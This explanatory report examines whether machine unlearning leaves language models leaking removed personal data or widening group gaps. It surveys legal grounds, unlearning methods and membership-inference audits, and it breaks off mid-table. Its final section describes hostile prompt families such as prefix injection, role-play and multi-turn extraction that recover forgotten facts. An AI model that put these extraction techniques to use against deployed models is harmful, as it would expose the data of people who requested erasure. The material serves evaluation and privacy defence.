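# Does machine unlearning make privacy leakage or bias worse? Unlearned models under adversarial probing

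## What unlearning promises, and three ways it can fall short

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates the current interest to around 2016, when engineers and policymakers began looking for a way to apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" to models. Since then, the aims have widened to include copyright and safety, and the models have grown from small classifiers to large language models.

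People usually describe unlearning as a privacy measure, but it can fall short in three ways. The unlearned model can still hold traces of the removed data. The change to the model can reveal who asked for the removal. Losing their data can also lower accuracy for groups that already had few examples. How serious these problems look depends on what the unlearned model is compared with, and researchers have used different baselines.

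### Why anyone removes data from a trained model

In the European Union the demand comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, research and other purposes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data protection authorities, ran a joint enforcement action on erasure in 2025, and 764 organisations answered the authorities' questions. Erasure is among the most frequently exercised data rights, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

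The right applies to a model only if the model still contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB takes the view that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone getting personal data out of it by reasonable means is insignificant. The French data protection authority, CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights against a non-anonymous model as well as against the dataset used to train it.

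CNIL and some legal scholars disagree about how far an organisation must go to comply. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy but accepts that its cost can justify a refusal, for example when a public figure asks a language-model developer for erasure. If an insurance model reveals the details of someone's claim settlement, however, the organisation must in principle propose a solution. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this position with that of legal scholars who hold that a person can demand full retraining, since no other method comes with a proven guarantee. Both positions create demand for a cheaper method. Organisations will want one if people can insist on retraining. Even if people cannot, CNIL expects organisations to grant requests they may refuse today once unlearning techniques improve.

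Other removals don't start with a personal request. A developer may want to remove a copyrighted book from a language model, or toxic text, or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The target in these cases is often a concept spread over many documents. Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are now both called "unlearning": removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data on the model's parameters, and suppression, which stops certain content from appearing in its output. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a developer could retrain an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman and still get pictures that resemble him, because the model generalises from the rest of its training data.

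### Why deleting the record leaves the model as it was

A neural network computes its predictions from a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. To set them, the training program repeatedly draws a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the model no longer uses the dataset, so an organisation can empty its database without changing how the model works. *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report for the EDPB, therefore calls for deleting both the record and its influence on the trained model.

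Removing the influence is the hard part, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons. Nobody has an efficient way to measure how one example changed a deep network's weights. Each correction also starts from the weights that all earlier corrections produced, so an early example affects every later step, including those on other people's data. Finally, training involves chance, in the order of the batches and the timing of parallel computations, so training twice on the same data produces two different models, and there is no single "model without this record" to go back to.

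### The data, the models and the main methods

The forget set is the data that someone wants removed from the model, and the retain set is the training data that stays. Unseen data is data the model never trained on. It is the standard for judging unlearning, because a perfectly unlearned model should respond to the forget set much as it does to comparable unseen data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents an attack that sorts records into these three classes.

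This report also distinguishes three models. The original model is the model before removal, the unlearned model is the model after removal, and the retrained model is what the developer would get by training without the forget set. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by comparison with the retrained model. Training involves chance, so it can produce a distribution of possible models. Under their definition, unlearning succeeds when training on a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution as never training on it. Methods that meet this standard are exact. Approximate methods change the original model's weights and aim for something close to the retrained model, in some cases with a mathematical bound on the difference. A developer cannot tell from the weights alone whether an approximate method has succeeded because, as Shrishak points out, two models can have similar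 weights even if their training data do not overlap at all.

Retraining is the simplest exact method. The developer deletes the forget set from the training data and trains the model again from scratch. This takes a lot of compute, often too much to be practical for large models, and the developer must still have the training data. Retraining guarantees only that the deleted records no longer contribute to the model. If the same fact appears in other documents, the retrained model can still learn it from those.

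Sharded retraining, which Bourtoule and colleagues call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), reduces the computation needed to retrain after a deletion. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, in the simplest case by majority vote. Each model is trained on its shard slice by slice, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains the record, starting from the last copy saved before that record was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The results were worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet,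 a large collection of labelled photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among the model's five highest-ranked labels) fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained network reduced that drop to about two points. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

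For large language models, most work is on approximate methods. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as a sum of two terms:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is small when the model gives the desired new response, such as "I don't know", to forget-set inputs. The retain loss is small when the model still does well on the retain set. The number λ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

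Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set, so each update makes that text less probable. It does not require a new response. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and running it too long can ruin the model's output entirely, which Liu and colleagues describe as catastrophic collapse. Even without collapse, it can make the deleted text far less probable than similar text the model has never seen. A retrained model would find the two about equally probable, so the gap may itself reveal the deletion.

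Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the gradient-ascent update as the forget-set text becomes less probable. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only rejected answers, which are the forget-set texts. Let r be the probability the current model gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods make the same update. With β at 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 by the time the text is ten times less probable, and it keeps shrinking as the probability falls. This makes collapse less likely, but does not ensure that training stops at the point a retrained model would have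 reached.

Representation misdirection (RMU) changes a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. On forget-set text, training pushes the activity at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive little useful information. On retain-set text, a second loss term keeps the activity close to the original model's. Developers have used RMU mainly on hazardous knowledge, such as in biology and cybersecurity, where the aim is to remove a capability rather than a particular person's record.

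### What leaks, and to whom

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, knowing that a patient's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease. Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data, such as an email or a phone number. Reconstruction means computing a removed record from the difference between two versions of a model. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks reconstruction as the most severe form of leakage, since the attacker obtains the data itself.

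Fairness needs a separate measure, the group gap, which is the difference between demographic groups in the model's accuracy or in how often it gives them a favourable prediction. A group gap can do harm without an attacker, but someone who deliberately probes the model can find gaps that an average over all users hides.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. The weakest attacker can only enter prompts and read the text or label that comes back. One who also sees probabilities learns how confident the model is in each possible answer, and confidence tends to be higher on training data. An attacker who has the weights, whether published by the developer or leaked, can inspect the model's internal activity, compress the model or train it further to try to recover the deleted material. The EDPB allows for such differences, saying that regulators may expect different levels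 of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

Someone who kept the old version of a model can compare it with the unlearned one. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the specific risk of unlearning to the existence of these two models, whose outputs and parameters differ in ways that carry information about the deleted data. An attack that uses both models is a two-version attack. Among the attacks that Qian and colleagues catalogue, those that infer the membership of deleted data from two versions use only the models' outputs, and some need only the labels. For some attacks, saved answers from the old model could therefore be enough, without the model itself.

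Such attackers are also realistic. According to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), users who ask for a deletion typically have access to the model both before and after it. Published weights are a bigger problem, since the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. CNIL advises developers to encourage recipients to delete or replace earlier versions, which is sensible but relies on the recipients' goodwill. Graßhoff and colleagues add that companies further down the supply chain build new models from old ones, often without the original developer or the person concerned knowing, and each new model may retain the deleted data.

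### Three comparisons

Suppose a company has trained a language model on customer emails, and 1,000 customers each ask it to remove one email. The figures here are invented. An attacker who tries to extract all 1,000 emails recovers 40% of them with the original model, 12% with the unlearned model, 5% with a retrained model, and 50% with the original and unlearned models together.

| Comparison | Question | Invented figures | Answer |
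|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned against retrained | Is the forgetting incomplete? | 12% against 5% | Yes, by 7 points |
| Unlearned against original | Is the new model worse than the old one? | 12% against 40% | No, it is better by 28 points |
| Both versions against one | Does the removal itself reveal something? | 50% against 40% | Yes, 10 points more than the old version alone |

The retrained model never trained on these emails, so its 5% needs explaining. Some of the emails may survive as quotations in replies from customers who did not ask for deletion, and others may be so formulaic that the model produces them by chance. An unlearning method can't be expected to do better than retraining, so the shortfall here is 70 emails, not 120. This shortfall is called residual leakage, which is leakage about the forget set that remains after unlearning and that a retrained model would not show.

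Compared with the original model, the company's unlearned model has 70% less extraction. The forgetting may still be incomplete, but unlearning has not made the model leakier overall, which would require an extraction rate above 40%. The total can also mislead, because the 120 emails might include a few that could not be extracted from the original model. For those customers, the removal would have made privacy worse even as the average improved.

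An attacker with both versions can extract more because the two models' probabilities differ most on the text the company removed. The attacker can generate many candidate emails with the old model and keep those to which the new model assigns a much lower probability. The right baseline for this attack is the 40% of emails that the attacker could already extract from the old copy. Against that baseline, the unlearning exposed 100 more emails. This is added leakage, meaning leakage that the unlearning created. Comparing the attack with the unlearned model's 12% would give an increase of 38 points, but most of that leakage was already possible with the old copy. If nobody outside the company ever had access to the original model, this risk does not arise, and the same unlearning run is simply an improvement.

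Reporting only the 12% leaves all three questions unanswered. The missing number is usually the retrained model's. Liu and colleagues note in their review of language-model unlearning that researchers lack this benchmark because retraining is too expensive. Much of the difficulty in measuring leakage comes from having to find a substitute for that benchmark.

The gap between groups can also be compared across the original, unlearned and retrained models. Deletion requests do not come evenly from everyone, and Shrishak warns that they harm minority classes more because real datasets are already unbalanced. If the gap widens by the same amount in the unlearned and retrained models, the missing data is the cause, and a more faithful unlearning algorithm would reproduce the problem. If it widens only in the unlearned model, the unlearning method is the cause.

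## How leakage from an unlearned model is measured

Auditors usually lack a retrained model to compare with, so they estimate that baseline from smaller experiments, most often with a membership test. In the version Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, the tester trains a model, unlearns the forget set, and then picks a record that is equally likely to come from the forget set or from data the model never trained on. An attacker receives the record and the unlearned model and guesses which kind of record it is. If unlearning worked as well as retraining, the attacker would be right half the time.

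A higher success rate is evidence of residual leakage. To learn whether unlearning made privacy worse, the auditor must also attack the original model.

### One threshold for all records

The simplest attack is a population test, which applies the same loss threshold to every record. The auditor computes the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and on an equal number of unseen records, then uses half of each group to find the threshold that best separates them. Records in the other half count as former training data if their loss is below that threshold. Developers of unlearning methods have mostly relied on tests like this and treated accuracy near 50% as success.

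A single loss threshold doesn't account for how much records differ. Any good classifier gives a clear photograph of a dog a low loss, even without training on it, but gives a blurred photograph of a half-hidden dog a high loss unless it trained on that photograph. If the blurred photograph has a middling loss after unlearning, that loss is ordinary for photographs in general but much lower than a model that never trained on it would give. A threshold chosen for the whole group will miss this.

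### A separate test for each record

Hayes and colleagues' own attack, U-LiRA (unlearning likelihood ratio attack), sets a separate standard for each record. It relies on shadow models, which the auditor trains on similar data to learn how models treat a record they have unlearned and a record they have never seen. For each record, the auditor:

1. trains a set of shadow models on data that includes the record, then unlearns it from each of them;
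2. trains a second set without the record;
3. takes the probability p that each model gives the record's correct label, and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1;
4. fits a normal curve to the scores of each set;
5. computes the score s from the model under test and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

If N(s; μ, σ²) is the height at s of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

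membership probability = N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(s; μ₀, σ₀²)]

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the models that unlearned the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ the models that never saw it. Above one half, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

The blurred photograph can serve as an example, with invented figures. Shadow models that unlearned it have a mean score of 2.0, and those that were never trained on it have a mean of 1.0. Both standard deviations are 0.5. The model under test gives the correct label a probability of 90%, so s = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. At that score, the curve for the models that unlearned the photograph has a height of 0.74 and the other curve has a height of 0.045, so the membership probability is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.045), or 94%. If unseen photographs typically score around 3, a population test would class this one as unseen.

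The same calculation detects over-unlearning. If the unlearning method pushes a record's score far below what a model not trained on it would give, the first curve lies to the left of the second, and an attacker can tell from the very low score that the record was unlearned.

Hayes and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They trained 256 classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population test's. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population test, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing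 between methods, but it is a poor guide to whether any of them is safe.

U-LiRA gives a result for each record, so it can also show which records unlearning harms. Most of the methods lowered the average membership probability for a large share of the forget set, but every method raised it for some images, leaving them less private than they were under the original model.

Unlearning worked even less well on PaLM 2, a Google language model. The team fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples plus sets of random strings, invented private facts and false answers, and then unlearned one set at a time. When they unlearned by continuing to train on the retained examples, the U-LiRA attack stayed above 80% accuracy on everything except the random strings. On those, the attack was least accurate after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning.

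A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. U-LiRA, for example, assumes that scores follow a normal curve and works badly if unlearning splits them into two clusters. Mathematical guarantees instead limit what any attacker could achieve. Under one common guarantee, the probability of any outcome from the unlearned model is at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small allowance δ, and the same holds in reverse. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) gives the cap on the best attacker's accuracy as ½e^ε + δ, which is about 55% when ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible.

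### Why average accuracy hides harm

Hayes and colleagues report accuracy averaged over all records, which can make a serious leak look trivial. Suppose an attacker has to tell 1,000 forgotten records from 1,000 unseen ones, identifies 50 of the forgotten ones with certainty, and guesses the rest. The attacker will be right about 51% of the time. That is close to chance, so the unlearning looks successful even though the attacker knows that 50 particular people's records were in the training data.

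An auditor can detect leakage about those people by measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The auditor makes the attack more cautious until it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unseen records, here one in 1,000, and then measures the share of forgotten records it still flags. In the example, this is at least 5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A different attacker who is right 60% of the time about everyone, and equally certain about each person, would have higher accuracy but a true-positive rate of only about 0.15% at this threshold.

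False positives matter because most people were never in the training data. An insurer looking for patients with a certain disease, for example, gains little from an attack that flags thousands of the wrong people. But an auditor who limits false positives to 0.1% needs at least 1,000 records the model wasn't trained on before that limit allows even one mistake, and some audits use 1% instead.

### How the choice of records changes the verdict

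Even a separate test for each record can miss leakage if the auditor tests the wrong records. Auditors usually choose records at random. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that a language model generalises so well to typical text that it responds to unseen examples much as it does to training examples. An attacker then struggles to tell the two apart even before unlearning, so the audit has little leakage to detect.

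U-LiRA+ follows the same procedure as U-LiRA but adds deliberately mislabelled records to the training data, such as "I love this movie so much!" with the label "negative". A model will hardly ever predict "negative" for this sentence unless it trained on that record, so any trace left after unlearning is easier to detect.

Du and colleagues tested U-LiRA+ on classifiers that guess a writer's age or income group from a comment. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn records from OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 21.01% to 1.63% in the ordinary U-LiRA audit. With the mislabelled records that U-LiRA+ uses, the rate after unlearning was 17.23%. An auditor using only the ordinary records would have approved a method that failed badly on the mislabelled ones. Retraining did erase the mislabelled records, so the remaining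 signal came from the unlearning method. Du and colleagues also built two attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning.

The 21.01% and 17.23% figures come from different records, so they don't show a fall from one to the other. The 17.23% figure applies to people whose data contradicts what the model would otherwise predict, and doesn't estimate the risk to an average person. Real datasets contain such records, through labelling errors or because some people's lives are unusual, but an experiment that deliberately mislabels records can't show how common they are.

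Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, avoid artificial labels. Their attack, RULI, first uses an ordinary membership attack on models that have not unlearned anything to find real records that are especially easy to identify as training data. They put these vulnerable records in a forget set with ones that are hard to identify, run the unlearning method, and measure leakage only on the vulnerable records. They compared the effect of changing the records with that of changing the attack, using an unlearning method called Scrub on CIFAR-10. The figures are true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, so guessing would score 1%.

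| Records tested | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one class | 1.13% | 1.7% |
| Vulnerable images, unlearned along with hard-to-identify ones | 8.6% | 11.8% |

The choice of records made far more difference than the choice of attack. Combining vulnerable and hard-to-identify images in the forget set also mattered. With gradient ascent followed by repair training, the rate was 6% when the forget set held only vulnerable images and 22.75% when it held both kinds. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch makes the correction too weak for the vulnerable images. This is not a general rule, since one of the four methods they tested did slightly better on the mixed set, but real deletion requests will usually include both kinds of records.

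RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA treats as one. Unlearning changes a model's behaviour on all data, including records it never trained on. An attacker who sees only the unlearned model therefore needs to know how such a model treats unseen records, and a retrained model is the wrong comparison. RULI trains shadow models for both cases and computes two ratios from the score s:

- privacy leakage = likelihood of s if the model unlearned the record / likelihood of s if it never saw the record but unlearned others
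- efficacy = likelihood of s if the model unlearned the record / likelihood of s if the developer retrained without it

RULI estimates the likelihoods from smoothed histograms, so the scores don't have to follow a normal curve. The two ratios can produce very different results. For a method that removes small weights and then retrains briefly on the retain set, the attack reached only 1.4% on privacy leakage at 1% false positives, but 23.3% on efficacy. The unlearned model was clearly different from a retrained one, but an outsider could hardly use the difference to identify anyone.

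### Scoring what a language model writes

Tests that need dozens of shadow models take too much compute for most large language models, so evaluators usually examine the text the model generates. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes a retrained baseline. Retraining was feasible because the forget set entered only during fine-tuning on news articles or Harry Potter material, so only that stage had to be repeated.

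Two tests of leakage use ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The test of verbatim memory gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the real one. The test of knowledge asks the model questions about the passage and compares its answers with the correct ones.

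Word overlap works best when the correct answer is short. In TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, one correct answer is a full sentence naming Moshe Ben-David as the author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. A model that gives the same sentence with the name Amos Golan matches most of the words but reveals nothing. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) therefore use a second model on TOFU to judge whether an answer implies the true one.

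The exact-match extraction rate is a stricter measure, the share of forget-set passages that the model reproduces word for word. It suits phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the answer useless, but a model that changed one word in every paragraph of a novel would score zero. The result also depends on the prompt. One remedy is the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly. Length is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the passage has 50 tokens and the shortest such prompt has 10, the ratio is 5. A prompt that short can contain little of the passage, so most of the text must come from the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found no change in this ratio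 for Harry Potter material after a well-known attempt to unlearn the books.

### Asking more than once

Most benchmarks take one answer per question and have the model choose the most probable token at each step. Deployed models usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so a user who repeats a question gets different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the leakage this allows with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k attempts:

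leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely an answer matches the forgotten one. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, leak@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An answer that appears 1% of the time has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts. To estimate leak@k, the team samples 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak, the estimate is 1 − C(200 − c, k)/C(200, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all sets of k answers from the 200 that contain at least one leak.

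On TOFU, NPO's score rose from 0.206 with one attempt to 0.745 with 128. The retrained model's score also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622, even though it never trained on the forgotten authors, because a model can guess many of the answers in 128 attempts. In a news example about the new number for bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, even the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts. NPO's residual leakage at 128 attempts is therefore about 0.12, the difference between its score and the retrained model's. This baseline weakens Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all existing methods fail to make a model forget. The original model scored 0.886, so NPO still improved privacy on this measure.

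Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When the team limited the model to its most probable tokens, the TOFU scores barely rose with more attempts, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. A company can impose that limit on its own service, but not on someone who has the model's weights.

Some methods scored below the retrained model. The team's own method scored only 0.041 at 128 attempts. The team counts this as success, which may be right for dangerous knowledge. But for personal data, a model that avoids an answer the retrained model would sometimes guess could reveal that someone asked for the data to be removed, and leak@k can't detect that.

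### The privacy-leakage score in MUSE

The MUSE benchmark includes a score, PrivLeak, that can detect forgetting in either direction. It starts from a membership attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least probable tokens in a text, because a model that trained on the text tends to find even these fairly probable. The evaluator then computes an AUC (area under the curve). In MUSE's convention, this is the chance that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen text. A value of 0.5 means that the attack can't tell them apart. The score compares this value with the retrained model's:

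PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Zero is ideal. A large negative value means that the forget set still looks too familiar, and a large positive value means that it looks suspiciously unfamiliar. These are some of the results for news articles, with overlap scores out of 100:

| Model | Verbatim overlap | Answers about forget set | PrivLeak | Answers about retain set |
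|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with retain-set outputs held close to the original's | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The first NPO variant scores very well on verbatim overlap but still answers many questions about the articles. Its PrivLeak score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, so an attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly by how unfamiliar they look to the model. The second variant comes close to the retrained model on verbatim overlap but hides membership hardly better than the original model. Gradient ascent has the best PrivLeak score of the three, but only because the model no longer produces useful text about anything.

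PrivLeak is a population test, so it can miss leakage that affects only a few records. It can also be unstable. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary strongly with the sample of texts, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

### Looking at the weights

Two models can give similar answers after very different changes to their weights. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examine those changes using three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should still know, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each weight, they measure how strongly a small change would affect the loss on a given text, square the result and average it over the texts. If F is the list of these values before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards, the change is

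‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. Ideally the change is large for the forget set and small for the other two. TRIAGE sorts updates into four classes: almost no change, change concentrated on the forget set, at least as much change on adjacent text, and damage throughout the model.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods of removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Llama-3.1-8B. Three hardly changed the model. RMU came closest to the ideal, with changes of 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on generic text. Direct preference optimization, from which NPO derives, changed adjacent text by 17.82% and the forget set by only 7.60%. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%.

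The classes also help explain why a model resists attack. When the researchers trained the models further to bring the knowledge back, RMU's accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 27 percentage points, while gradient ascent's rose by about one point at most. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it could recover little knowledge of any kind, so its resistance didn't mean it had hidden the knowledge better.

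TRIAGE does not measure privacy leakage. A large change in the weights doesn't prove that an unlearning method removed the knowledge, because the method may only have suppressed it. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the weights, which could mean either that they failed or that removing a few invented biographies requires only a small change.

### Probes that add information

When an evaluator recovers forgotten knowledge with a specially designed prompt or a little further training, the prompt or training may have supplied some of that knowledge. Feng and colleagues argue that many evaluations cannot rule this out and therefore cannot show what the model retained.

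The main example is an attack that searches for a 100-token prefix to put before every question. Earlier researchers had used such a prefix to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The test has about 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying 55% of the answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain those answers.

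This calculation shows only that there is enough room, so the team also ran an experiment. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers. They then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a prefix, and gave the prefix to the untouched model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried facts or simply made the model better at answering such questions. The untouched model had unlearned nothing, so the gain could not be recovered knowledge.

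Training an unlearned model on the retain set can also raise its score on the forget set without restoring any forgotten knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did better on questions about the others, whom it had never encountered, evidently because the questions share patterns.

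Measured leakage also depends on the answer format. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when evaluators took the most probable letter from A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. An evaluator would conclude from the first score that the knowledge had survived, but would see little sign of it in the second.

Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators state how much information a probe could add and keep it within a fixed budget. They also want results reported in several answer formats, chosen to match how people will use the model. They recommend tests of exact memorisation, such as the compression ratio. If a short prompt still produces a passage the model was meant to forget, that is strong evidence that unlearning has failed, but finding no such prompt does not show that it has succeeded.

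Their experiments cover only a few models and two unlearning methods, and they do not show that earlier reports of recovered knowledge were wrong. The objection also applies to some tests more than others. A membership test adds no facts to the model, and leak@k supplies only the question, although it counts lucky guesses as leakage. For all of these tests, the most direct check is to run the same probe on a model that never trained on the forget set and count only the unlearned model's excess score as residual leakage.

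## What hostile prompts get out of an unlearned model

An attacker who has only the unlearned model can reword a question, ask for the answer in pieces, or search automatically for a prompt that produces it. In most published tests, such prompts recover less from the unlearned model than from the original. They can still recover more than they would from a retrained model, although few researchers check whether they do. Unlike the original, the unlearned model can also reveal which questions someone wanted it to stop answering, because it may refuse them or answer them oddly.

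### Why the knowledge survives

Most approximate methods train a model to stop giving an answer, which is possible without removing the information behind it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how. As a language model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers R, called its hidden state. The output layer then gives every possible next token a score:

scores = W × R + b

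where W and b are weights. A further step turns the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises all the scores equally. A fact stored as a position along v then has no effect on what the model writes, but anyone who can read R can still recover it.

The team proves a limit for each side of this. Let μ be the average position along v for a given secret, τ² the variance of random noise along v, and ε the largest change in any score from moving one unit along v, after subtracting the change common to all scores. Then, if the noise follows a normal curve and doesn't depend on the secret or the prompt:

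- information about the secret in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ
- information about the secret in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) measures how widely the positions are spread, and equals their variance if they also follow a normal curve. When ε is 0, the output reveals nothing, but if the variance of the positions is 15 times that of the noise, the hidden state still holds at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, enough to pick out one of four equally likely answers.

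This proves only that a model can suppress a fact while keeping it. To find out whether unlearned models do, the team trained a separate output layer, or probe, for each layer of an unlearned model to turn that layer's hidden states into text. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. One question, based on a news article, was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the last gave the correct answer, 2005. NPO had cut the model's verbatim overlap with the forgotten articles from 56.3 to 0.3, yet probes at several layers could still reproduce much of the articles' text.

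RMU, which works by disrupting hidden states, had done well in an earlier test where a simple probe chose between multiple-choice answers. The new probes, which could write free text, recovered more hazardous biology from the RMU model than from the NPO model, even though the RMU model scored lower on the ordinary multiple-choice test.

Feng and colleagues' objection to probes that add information applies here, because a probe trained on most of the forget set may have learned some of the answers, or the patterns they follow, from that training. The main results compare the unlearned models with the original but not with a retrained model, so they don't show how much of the recovered text is residual leakage. Reading hidden states also requires the model's weights. Someone who can only send prompts has to find wording that makes the model use what it still stores.

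### The same prompts on all three models

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the original, retrained and unlearned models with the same hostile prompts. Its unlearning method, also called Nullify, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a correction to the hidden states in ten of the model's layers while the model reads a prompt. To find the correction's direction, the team takes the average hidden state when forget-set questions come with "I don't know" and subtracts the average when the same questions come with their true answers. The correction therefore pushes the model away from the memorised answers. A second calculation keeps it close to zero for questions about the retain set.

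The team used a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU's invented authors and about 11,200 prompts from six families:

- prefix injection, which dictates how the reply should begin;
- role-play, which gives the model a character to speak as;
- few-shot elicitation, which first shows the model other questions with their answers;
- partial-answer elicitation, which supplies part of the answer;
- multi-turn extraction, which leads up to the question over several messages;
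- cloze and multiple choice, which leave a gap to fill or offer a list of options.

The figures are the percentage of replies that contain the exact words of the true answer.

| Prompts | Original | Retrained | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 63.3 | 8.7 | 22.2 |
| Role-play | 43.4 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Few-shot elicitation | 38.8 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Partial-answer elicitation | 20.2 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
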